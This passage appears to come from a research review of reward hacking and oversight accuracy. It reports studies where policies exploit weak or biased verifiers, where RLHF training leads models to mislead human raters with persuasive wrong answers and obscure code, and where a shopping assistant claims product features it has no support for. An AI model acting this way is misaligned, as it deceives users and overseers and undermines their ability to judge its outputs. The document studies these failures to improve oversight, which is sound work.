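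The accuracies on strong answers are below 50% because Zhang and colleagues counted ties as errors. Part of the improvement may therefore come from more detailed rubrics producing fewer ties, rather than from better judgement of which answer is best. They also identified the top answers by which model wrote them, so their check would miss a bad answer that the rubric scored highly.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the outcome. The researchers chose this so that disagreements between a rubric writer and a separate judge would not obscure the effect of the refinements. The win rates therefore measure how well the policy learned to produce responses that GPT-4.1 rates highly. The HealthBench scores, which are a partial check on this, also rose, from 30.0 to 35.1.

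Excellent examples did not help every kind of overseer. Zhang and colleagues also trained conventional reward models on GPT-4.1's preferences between pairs of medical answers. The resulting win rate was 26.8% when the pairs came from the untrained policy and 22.4% when they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. An overseer trained only on another model's excellent answers may badly judge the policy's own answers, which are the ones it has to score.

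### Weak and strong verifiers with the same rubrics

Zhang and colleagues changed the rubrics and kept the verifier. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) instead varied the verifier while keeping the rubrics fixed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one in others. Their reference was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

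Before training, they compared each verifier's decisions with the panel's majority vote on the starting policy's answers.

| Verifier | Domain | Agreement with panel | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

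The error figures look small because they are shares of all decisions. According to the panel, the starting policy met only about 29% of the medical criteria, so most decisions concerned criteria that the answer failed. Together, these figures imply that roughly 31% of the credits the weak verifier gave in medicine were wrong before training began, compared with about 16% for the strong one. Training rewards the policy for earning credits, so these percentages describe the risk better than overall agreement does.

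Mahmoud and colleagues defined an exploitation rate to track how much of the policy's newly gained credit was false. Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria that the verifier now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Verifier | Exploitation rate in medicine | Exploitation rate in science |
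|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In medicine, the strong verifier's rate stayed near the level that an audit of its errors on the starting policy's answers would have predicted, while the weak verifier's rate climbed to about twice that level. The rise under the weak verifier was the same, about 25 points, for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

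The exploitation rate can rise because the policy is finding false credits faster, or because real improvements are running out and false credits make up a larger share of new credits. Both may have happened here. The panel's score for the medical policy trained with the weak verifier rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in 250 steps, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak verifier's score kept rising.

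Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the reason for each of about 53,000 false credits, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. The verifier had accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion in 36% of cases, credited something the answer only implied in 35%, and accepted a related but different point in 29%. These proportions were nearly the same for both verifiers and throughout training, even though the weak verifier gave about seven times as many false credits. The policy seems to have exploited ordinary errors more often, without discovering new kinds.

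Results were similar on HealthBench, which was not used in training. The starting policy scored 21.4 out of 100. With the weak verifier, the score peaked at 29.3 at step 200 and fell to 27.7 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. (The paper's text gives a quarter, but the scores in its table work out to 19%.) With the strong verifier, the score reached 31.9 and ended at 31.6. The weak verifier therefore produced a worse policy than the strong one, but a much better policy than the starting one.

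Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the verifiers with human experts on answers from older models. On a measure that gives equal weight to passes and fails, the strong verifier scored about 80 out of 100 in both domains, the same as the panel members. The weak verifier scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. This difference of four to six points in agreement with experts accompanied a large difference in how much the policy exploited each verifier. Each training setup had only one run, so some of the difference between policies may be luck.

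### High rubric scores for worse answers

Even with the strong verifier, judges who did not use the rubrics rated the medical answers worse after training. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the final policy's answers with the starting policy's. The judge models preferred the final policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the starting policy on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the final policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality.

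The rubrics probably caused much of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. The policy's answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and included more false statements.

The overseer here is the rubric and the verifier together, and it gave higher scores to answers that the rubric-free judges rated as worse. Measuring how accurately the verifier applied each criterion could not reveal this, even on the best-scoring answers, because the rubric left out the relevant penalties.

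Refining rubrics on excellent answers might not fix the problem either. When Zhang and colleagues classified the changes GPT-4.1 made to medical rubrics, 56.5% of the new penalties and prohibitions came from comparing good answers and only 43.5% from comparing great ones. Great answers contain fewer obvious mistakes to prohibit, so an overseer may need to see bad answers to score the best ones correctly.

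The size of the decline is less certain than its direction. The rubric-free judges were instructed to pay special attention to factual errors and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several mistakes, which would count against the trained policy's long answers. On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, although the physicians' rubrics scored the trained policy higher. A stronger verifier also helped by this standard. In medicine, overall quality fell by 0.95 points with the strong verifier and 2.26 with the weak one, and in science it fell by 0.31 and 1.65.

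### Judges with a deliberate bias

Mahmoud and colleagues' runs involved many kinds of error at once. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a testbed in which the overseer has one known flaw. An ordinary judge gives each answer a clean score, which serves as the gold score. A second judge checks for one irrelevant feature and adds a bonus of 0.5 if it finds that feature. The policy trains on the sum of the two.

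The experiments tested four features: particular words, a warm tone, self-praise and a fixed format. Each feature was the target in two training runs of Qwen3-4B, one on instruction-following tasks and one on medical questions. Exploitation counted as starting at the step when the combined score had pulled away from the clean score and the feature had become common among the answers with the highest combined scores.

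The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. The bonus was the same size in every run, but exploitation began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. It never began in the other two runs, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this was because the policy rarely produced the rewarded feature on those tasks. The overseer's bias alone therefore did not determine whether or when the policy would exploit it in a run of limited length.

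When exploitation began also depended on whether the feature tended to appear in successful answers. Wang and colleagues calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, dividing the odds that a successful answer had the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. In the two self-praise runs, the ratios were 0.53 and 0.57, so the feature was more common in unsuccessful answers, and exploitation began only after step 450. In the three runs where exploitation began earliest, the ratios were between 0.91 and 1.09. Their explanation is that training on the real task also reinforces features that often accompany good work, so the policy earns the bonus more often. Six runs are too few to prove this, but exploitation began earlier in runs with higher ratios on both tasks, and the order stayed the same when Wang and colleagues changed the size of the bonus.

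Policies that exploited a bias sometimes still improved over the starting policy. The starting policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training with only the clean judge raised this to 47.4. The final score was 44.4 with the bias for particular words and 43.2 with the bias for tone, but it fell to 36.1 with the self-praise bias. On an instruction-following benchmark, the policy ended up worse than before training with each of the three exploited biases.

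### Which flaw a policy exploits first

Real judges have several flaws at once, and a policy may exploit only some of them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which flaw a policy would exploit first. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on math problems, using a language model as the judge to compare each answer to the correct one. Some such judges accept answers that contain no mathematics. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 kinds of these answers and seven judges.

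Before training, they measured how often the starting policy wrote each kind of empty answer and how often the judge accepted it. Multiplying the two gives the exposure, the rate at which the policy would be rewarded for that kind of answer at the start of training. Each training step had 256 answers, so the expected number of rewarded empty answers of that kind per step is 256 times the exposure.

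Only 19 of about 175,000 answers from the starting policy were empty, and without any changes to it, the policy exploited none in 300 steps. This fits the theoretical result that errors on very improbable outputs are harmless for a time. To study exploitation, the researchers first fine-tuned the policy on a mixture of its own correct answers and empty ones, with each kind of empty answer making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples.

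Of the 36 main training runs, 12 led to exploitation. In all 12, the kind of exploit with the highest exposure took hold first. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the first kind correctly in only 6 of these runs, and the policy's frequency alone in 2. The 12 runs are not fully independent, because they began from only three fine-tuned policies.

Six further runs, each with a fine-tuned policy of its own, tested the product more strictly by putting its two factors in conflict. Two of them, using the same judge, show how the calculation works:

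| Run | Kind of empty answer | Share of starting policy's answers | Judge's acceptance rate | Expected rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 |
| 1 | B | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 |
| 2 | B | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 |
| 2 | C | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 |

Kind A took hold first in run 1, although the judge accepted kind B more often. Kind B took hold first in run 2, although the policy wrote kind C more often. The exposure score predicted which kind took hold first in all six runs.

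The difficulty of the prompts also affected whether a judge's false positives did harm. Lyu and colleagues repeated 12 runs with easy problems in place of hard ones. The policy exploited the judge in 7 of the 12 original runs and in none of the repeats. GRPO's normalization explains much of this difference. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)). Vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and 64% of answers to easy ones, which gives advantages of about 1.9 and 0.7. In addition, an empty answer gains probability only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's average answer, and on easy problems the average answer usually passes.

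A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers predicted these risks poorly. One judge averaged 97.9% accuracy on the policy's right and wrong answers, yet the policy exploited it on hard problems in all three runs. The model that judge was fine-tuned from was less accurate, at 93.3%, but the policy exploited it in only one of three runs. The more accurate judge accepted several kinds of empty answer far more often, and a test on ordinary answers contained almost none of these. But high accuracy does not itself cause exploitation. Another judge was 98.5% accurate and rejected nearly all empty answers, and the policy never exploited it.

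These results support checking the bad outputs that an overseer accepts, but they also show that accuracy on the best-scoring outputs depends on the policy as well as the overseer. *Checking the Checkers* likewise calls a systematic false positive exploitable only if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In six runs, another kind of empty answer later became common, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once most answers in a group are accepted exploits, only an answer with an even higher acceptance rate has a positive advantage. The starting policy's habits thus mattered most at first, and the judge's highest scores mattered more as training continued, as policy gradient theory would suggest.

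When one flaw is fixed, the policy may exploit another. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject the kind of answer that had become common before. The policy exploited a different kind instead, after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. All these experiments used one small policy and known flaws that the researchers had taught it, so they do not show how often exploitation would begin naturally in larger models.

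### Equal agreement, different policies

Two overseers with similar average agreement with a reference can train policies of very different quality. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial tasks with up to 12 verifiers, and used three leading models as the reference. On hard medical questions, the verifiers Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3-8B both had an F1 score (which combines missed and false credits) of about 0.76 against the reference. The policy trained with Gemma was among the best, but the policy trained with Qwen3-8B ended up worse than before training.

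Qwen3-8B judged a policy built from the same model, which may have made the judge's errors easier to exploit. But Plesner and colleagues did not examine which errors caused the failure, measure accuracy on the best-scoring answers or repeat the runs under controlled conditions. Their results show that average agreement can leave out something important, but not that the missing factor was accuracy on the best-scoring answers.

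Plesner and colleagues' wider findings are reassuring about imperfect overseers. Policies trained with Gemma 4 26B scored on average only one point out of 100 below those trained with the best verifier for each task, although grading with Gemma cost about 99% less than the reference method. Average agreement was also of some use in identifying poor verifiers, since training with LFM2 24B, which had an F1 score of 0.54, led to poor results. However, Plesner and colleagues chose Gemma after seeing the results and did not test specifically for exploitation, so using it may carry risks that longer training would reveal.

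In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) could examine errors more precisely because they had an exact gold score. A model with 4 billion parameters had to explain why a computer system had allowed or blocked a request, based on ten features of the request. A program worked out which features had determined each decision, and the gold score was high if the explanation cited those features and no others. They trained the model against verifiers with different faults. Before training, they measured how often each verifier ranked a pair of test explanations in the wrong order, counting ties as half an error.

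| Verifier | Pairs in the wrong order | Final gold score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.87 |
| Missing one of the system's rules | 2–4% | 0.84–0.88 |
| Ignores unnecessary features (version 1) | 21% | 0.64–0.67 |
| Ignores unnecessary features (version 2) | 13% | 0.69 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 14% | 0.65–0.68 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 31% | 0.64 |
| Checks only the decision | 50% | 0.71 |

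The starting policy scored 0.73. When the verifier ignored unnecessary features, the policy learned to cite almost everything, and the proxy score rose while the gold score fell. This is a clear case of a verifier giving undeserved credit to the outputs it scores highest. But random misreadings did about as much damage, even though they gave the policy no particular trick to learn. The verifier that checked only the decision did little direct harm, but it soon gave every explanation full marks, so the policy learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps.

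Average pairwise error was more useful here than the simple version of the claim suggests. Arunkumar and colleagues multiplied it by the share of training steps in which the scores differed, and the result tracked the damage closely, provided they fitted over-generous and over-strict verifiers separately. For the same amount of error, over-generous verifiers did about 2.3 times as much damage as over-strict ones. The researchers deliberately tested some padded explanations, which cited too many features, so the average already covered the bad outputs that training would favor. The average error on a random sample of ordinary explanations might have been less informative.

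The effect was smaller in other setups. In ten further runs with different software and models, a verifier that ignored unnecessary features always left the policy worse than the exact verifier did, but by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference, including the precision of the model's weights and the number of weights they trained, but none accounted for it.

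## Experiments with human overseers

In most experiments so far, software did all the scoring. Studies with people can test whether raters still like the outputs that a reward model scores highest. With an answer key, these studies can also test whether training has made the raters easier to fool. A good result on the first test does not guarantee one on the second, because a reward model is trained on raters' judgments and can reproduce their mistakes.

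### Summaries that people stopped preferring

Stiennon and colleagues ran the first kind of test in their 2020 study of Reddit summaries. They took an early version of their reward model, which had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 47,000 human comparisons, and trained a range of policies against it with progressively weaker KL penalties. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the Reddit users' own.

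With light optimization, labellers liked the summaries more. With heavier optimization, they liked them much less than the reward model predicted, and eventually, the higher the reward model rated a policy, the less they liked its summaries. One over-optimized policy, 250 nats from its starting point, wrote long, odd and poor summaries that still conveyed the rough gist of the post. The study's two main policies were only 14 and 18 nats from their starting point.

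The reward model's training data contained almost nothing like these summaries. It included only one policy trained with reinforcement learning, which was 1.8 nats from its starting point, and the strongest selection was best-of-63, at 3.2 nats. The collapse therefore probably had more to do with the policy producing outputs unlike the reward model's training data than with errors on the starting policy's own best outputs. Best-of-n results give some support for this. The largest n tested was 2,048, which is still only 6.6 nats, and quality held up much better with reward models than with ROUGE.

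A bias towards length may explain part of the failure. When labellers edited summaries to improve them, the final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the edited version 87% of the time if the edit made the summary longer, close to the 89% for people. If the edit made the summary shorter, the model preferred the edited version 64% of the time, compared with 76% for people.

The researchers dealt with the problem partly by collecting new comparisons. The final reward model was trained on roughly 65,000 comparisons, about 12,000 of which included a summary from a policy trained against the early version. Labellers preferred summaries from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written ones 61% of the time.

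The labellers' preferences were a fairly good gold standard here, because anyone can check a summary of at most 48 tokens against a short post. Labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Reaching this level of agreement took close supervision. In an earlier project with similar methods, labellers approved of summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor.

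### Raters who approved more wrong answers

An answer is harder to check when it depends on a long text or a complicated program. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied two such tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

In the reading task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. Raters earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from the policy before or after training.

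The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy for each task. For reading, they used two reward models in separate runs, a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and a task-specific one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the problem's two simplest tests. The gold standard was the answer key for reading and, for programming, the full set of tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

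| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved more outputs after training, but correctness barely improved. The false positive rates cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't be explained by the remaining mistakes being on harder questions. Each rate is based on about 100 questions, so increases of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be due to chance. However, the programming result comes from only ten raters, and the increase in their error rates was barely significant (p = 0.049).

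Wen and colleagues counted "not sure" as disapproval, which probably affects the size of these figures. An argument that moved a rater from unsure to mildly convinced of a wrong answer would count as a new false positive. But raters on the reading task also became fully confident in more of the wrong answers.

Raters put at least as much effort into judging the trained policy's outputs as the starting policy's. They used the full three minutes on the reading task for both, and they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But their usual checks were less effective. The starting policy's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while some of the trained policy's wrong programs passed all of a rater's three to five tests. One of these passed only 26.8% of the full tests, whereas the starting policy's program for the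 same problem passed 58.3% but contained an error that was easy to spot. The trained policy's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex control flow. In the reading task, its arguments contradicted themselves less often, and raters found its invented evidence more convincing.

The programming reward would have looked good if judged by average agreement. Its correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two raters.

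As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies directly on the gold standard and had people judge 160 of the same questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with imperfect rewards. This suggests that those rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the misleading outputs.

### Doubts about the training setup

A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how far the reading results apply to ordinary training. They inspected the code and found that it cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the policy. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the passage.

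Under these conditions, the policy usually could not work out the right answer, and the reward model could not distinguish it from wrong answers. The policy could raise its score almost only by arguing more persuasively. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code with the general reward model, the trained policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then gave both models the full passages, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the proxy score rose. The full passages therefore accounted for most of the improvement.

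Wen and colleagues replied that cut-off inputs and reward models with limited information are part of a realistic setup, since busy raters do not read everything either. In their control experiment, training on the answer key raised correctness, so there was some room to improve. The critique does not change the fact that raters approved more wrong answers, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, rerun the task-specific reward model or retrain the programming policy. In the programming task, the setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

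The reading experiment is weak evidence about overseer accuracy on the best-scoring outputs. A reward model without access to the passage will assess correctness badly on all outputs, not only the best-scoring ones, and an ordinary audit against the answer key would probably have revealed the problem. The programming experiment is more relevant because its reward agreed with raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another.

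Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a case where the policy did have the information it needed. A shopping assistant based on Llama-3-8B answered questions about a product's features. The customer could see only the price, while the assistant had a table of features, some marked as unknown. The researchers compared the model before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

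| What the table showed about the feature | Assistant claimed it before training | Assistant claimed it after training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three cases were equally common in the test, so the share of the assistant's positive claims that the table supported fell from 73% to 39%. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions about the same features suggested that it still tracked the facts but had become less likely to report them. A customer who rates the conversation before receiving the product cannot tell which claims are unsupported.

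In two studies with 1,200 and 300 people, Liang and colleagues used human participants to check an AI judge that labelled misleading styles of writing, such as true statements chosen to create a false impression. The participants agreed with one another only slightly better than chance, while the AI judge matched the majority view 70% to 90% of the time. These results show that a panel of ordinary raters can be a poor standard for judging subtle deception, but the studies did not test whether customers believed the false claims.

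### Debate and consultancy

More persuasive outputs can make an overseer more accurate. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found this in debate, one form of oversight, when they selected arguments for persuasiveness (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*).

The judges had to choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story that they could not read. Models that had read the story gave them information in one of two ways. In debate, two copies of a model argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In consultancy, a single model argued for one assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge asked questions. In both, a tool marked which quotations came from the story, and the total length was the same.

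To make the models more persuasive, the researchers sampled several arguments and kept the one that a preference model, which also could not see the story, found most convincing. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, stronger selection made consultancy less accurate and debate more accurate. The debate result came from comparing 20 debaters that differed in both the underlying model and the amount of selection, so not all of the improvement was due to selection. The debate result also held with judges whose preferences had played no part in the selection.

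People judged only the arguments selected by best-of-16:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The human figures come from 21 judges, whom the researchers chose from 30 for their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. Debate's advantage was clear when people read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and marginal when they could also take part (p = 0.048). Khan and colleagues gave people only selected arguments. The study therefore shows that people can judge debates well when the arguments have been selected, but the evidence that selection improves accuracy comes from AI judges.

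### Why the form of oversight can reverse the effect

In consultancy, let a be the rate at which judges accept the consultant's answer when it is right, and b the rate when it is wrong. Since each case comes up half the time, the judge's accuracy is

1/2 + (a − b)/2.

Selecting for persuasiveness makes judges approve both right and wrong answers more often. If approval of wrong answers rises more, average approval goes up while accuracy goes down. For example, if half the answers are right and approval rises from 85% to 95% for right answers and from 45% to 70% for wrong ones, average approval increases from 65% to 82.5%, while accuracy drops from 70% to 62.5%. If judges eventually approved everything, accuracy would be 50%. Khan and colleagues found that consultants arguing for wrong answers gained more from selection. They suggest that the models were already good at defending right answers,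 so selection mainly helped with wrong ones.

In a debate, the judge cannot accept both sides. The researchers describe each side's persuasiveness with an Elo rating, as in chess. If the rating of the debater with the right answer is higher by D points, the judge chooses correctly with probability

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Accuracy depends only on D, the difference between the two sides' ratings. If selection makes both sides more eloquent and raises their ratings equally, accuracy stays the same, much as GRPO removes an overseer's general generosity by subtracting the group mean. In the experiments, more persuasive debaters gained more when they defended the right answer. An increase in D from 100 to 200 would raise accuracy from 64% to 76%.

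Debate depends on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood, and that requires the judge to have something to check. When Khan and colleagues let models argue without quotations, the AI judge became less accurate, because a debater with the wrong answer could invent a consistent story. They also warn that their models had already had RLHF training that favors honesty, and that a deceptive model might behave differently. Debate can also fail if the honest side argues badly. This was the most common cause of human judges' mistakes, and the weak arguments usually had poorly chosen quotations.

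Khan and colleagues' study is useful to compare with Wen and colleagues' reading task because both used questions from the same collection. Wen and colleagues' raters could read the passage, but they had only three minutes and heard only one side. Khan and colleagues' judges never saw the story, but they heard an opponent who had a strong incentive to point out false claims. The studies also used different models and optimized them differently, so the comparison alone does not prove that the opponent caused the difference in results.

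### The agent score difference

A judge's accuracy can be a misleading measure of an oversight method even before any selection for high-scoring outputs. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) gives the example of a judge who always believes the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer to more than 90% of a sample of school math problems, so this judge would be more than 90% accurate. But the model would get the same reward for arguing for a wrong answer, so training would give it no incentive to stay truthful.

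They propose measuring how much more a model earns by arguing for the truth. Let p be the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after a model has argued for it, and q the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after a model has argued for that instead. The agent score difference is

log p − log q.

The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they don't have to add up to 1. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. For the judge who believes everything, both are 1 and the difference is 0.

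The measure fits the theory of KL-penalized training. If log p and log q are the proxy scores, and the starting policy is equally likely to argue for either answer, then at the optimum it argues for the true one with probability

e^(difference/β) / (1 + e^(difference/β)).

With a difference of 0.29, the policy is truthful 57% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 0.1, so stronger optimization makes it more truthful. If the difference were −0.29, the policy would be untruthful 95% of the time at β = 0.1.

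The average difference over many questions can hide the questions where the difference is negative. Suppose the difference is 0.5 on 70 questions and −0.3 on 30 others. The average is 0.26, which looks reassuring, but a policy that learned what is rewarded on each question would argue for the false answer on all 30. An auditor should also report the share of questions with a negative difference.

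Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested the measure on 100 school math problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and five AI agents, some of which could use a calculator. They used a bounded score instead of logarithms. Debate gave the truth the largest advantage. A simplified version of RLHF, in which the judge sees one argument for one answer, did no better than scoring the model by its agreement with the judge's own unaided opinion. Consultancy did worse than both, perhaps because talking to the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate.

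In the simplified RLHF setting, as in debate, more persuasive agents tended to have a larger score difference in favor of the truth. This goes against the idea that persuasive models always make single-argument oversight worse. However, these agents differed mainly in general ability, and nobody had selected or trained them to persuade this judge. A more capable model may explain correct answers better without having learned what the judge will overlook. The experiment was also small and had no human judges.

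### Sandwiching experiments under selection

A sandwiching experiment tests whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. Non-experts judge the model's answers with help from an AI system, and researchers compare their verdicts with those of experts, who can tell which answers are right. The experiment measures how much of the accuracy gap between unaided non-experts and experts the help closes. Khan and colleagues' study has this structure, and its experts are people who had access to the story. An earlier study measured such people's accuracy at 89% on similar questions. If 89% is taken as the expert level, debate closed 97% of the gap for human judges, and consultancy closed 62%. Khan and colleagues think the true expert level was higher, because they kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly. If it was 100%, debate closed 70% of the gap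 and consultancy closed 45%.

Aided non-experts could score well in such an experiment and still be unable to supervise training safely. Suppose the starting policy is right half the time, and they accept 90% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. They are 90% accurate, and 90% of the answers they approve are right. Suppose that after training on their approval, the policy is still right half the time but its mistakes are harder to spot, so they still accept 90% of right answers but now accept 40% of wrong ones. Their accuracy falls to 75%, and only 69% of the answers they approve are right. Their approval rate rises from 50% to 65%, which a developer could mistake for progress.

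Overseers' accuracy on outputs selected to please them needs to be measured separately, because their accuracy on ordinary outputs can't be used to predict even whether it will be higher or lower. Researchers could measure both by having the same group of aided non-experts judge unselected outputs and best-of-n winners at several values of n, without telling them which are which. Reporting the false positive rate separately would show whether wrong answers become more convincing as n increases.

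Experiments on AI assistance also need to select outputs using the judgments of raters who have that assistance. An AI assistant may easily catch the misleading outputs of a policy trained only against unaided raters, but a policy trained against the raters and the assistant together could learn to mislead both. Khan and colleagues' preference model came close to this kind of selection, since it chose arguments for use in the debate itself. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most research on helping raters, including work on AI critiques and automatically generated tests, had not evaluated the help on subtle, misleading errors.

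Raters' confidence is also not always a reliable sign that they are right. In Khan and colleagues' debates, ignoring human judgments made with less than 75% confidence raised accuracy to 94% on the remaining 65% of questions. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, training the model made raters certain about more of its wrong answers, so a similar filter would have let many of them through.

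## Comparisons across many reward models

Scoring a reward model on a benchmark takes far less computation than training a policy with it, so developers often choose reward models by their benchmark scores. To test how well this works, researchers score many reward models on a benchmark, use each one for best-of-n or training, and correlate the scores with the quality of the results. The correlation depends heavily on which reward models they include. Because of range restriction, the same benchmark gives a low correlation across reward models of similar quality and a high one across a set that runs from useless to excellent.

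### Accuracy as a predictor of the result

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same comparisons but flipped a different share of the labels for each. (This is not the team that studied misled raters.) They used each reward model in turn as the gold standard and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. They optimized Llama-3-8B-Instruct against each reward model, using best-of-1,280 and PPO (an older reinforcement learning method) without a KL penalty.

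They measured the outcome as the gain in gold score from optimizing against the proxy, divided by the gain from optimizing against the gold model in the same way. This ratio is recovery applied to a whole policy. They then correlated it with the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used set of prompts, each with a better and a worse response.

| Method | Spearman correlation | Kendall's tau | Mean reciprocal rank |
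|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1,280 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| PPO | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

The last column shows how well accuracy picks out the best proxy. The score is 1 if the most accurate proxy produced the best result, 1/2 if it produced the second best, and so on. Picking one of nine proxies at random would score 0.31 on average.

Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak. The correlations are moderate, but proxies with similar accuracy could give quite different results. The gold score hardly fell as n grew with one gold model, but with another it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, even though some of these proxies were about as accurate as those in the first case. This could not happen in the normal model of selection, where pairwise accuracy equals 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π and so fixes the correlation r, which determines the result at every n. So some of these proxies' errors were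 not simple random noise.

The PPO figure also varies between experiments. Without a KL penalty, the Spearman correlation was 0.61 in the main experiment but 0.48 in a separate comparison of KL penalties. In that comparison, a penalty coefficient of 0.05 gave a correlation of 0.67. A moderate penalty may make results more predictable, but the apparent gain of 0.19 is not much larger than the 0.13 difference between the two figures without a penalty.

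### Which responses the test contains

The choice of test responses can matter more than the number of prompts. Wen and colleagues ranked the responses to each prompt by gold score and built tests that paired a response from one band of the ranking with a response from a lower band. The most predictive tests paired middling responses with poor ones for best-of-n, and very good responses with middling ones for PPO. The researchers suggest that PPO optimizes harder, so the policy's outputs rank higher by gold score and accuracy there matters more.

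This supports a moderate version of the claim, in which the range of scores where accuracy is important moves up as optimization gets stronger. But the bands group responses by gold score, so a bad response with a very high proxy score falls in the lowest band. The best-of-n result may therefore partly reflect the need to reject such responses. Best-of-1,280 is also fairly strong selection, at about 6.2 nats.

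Testing on the policy's own outputs did not consistently predict results better than testing on other models' outputs. Accuracy on responses from the policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, correlated at 0.64 with the best-of-n results, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for responses from three other models. For PPO, the correlation was slightly higher for the policy's own responses, at 0.65 compared with 0.53 to 0.60 for the others. Most of these figures vary by about 0.04 between samples of test responses.

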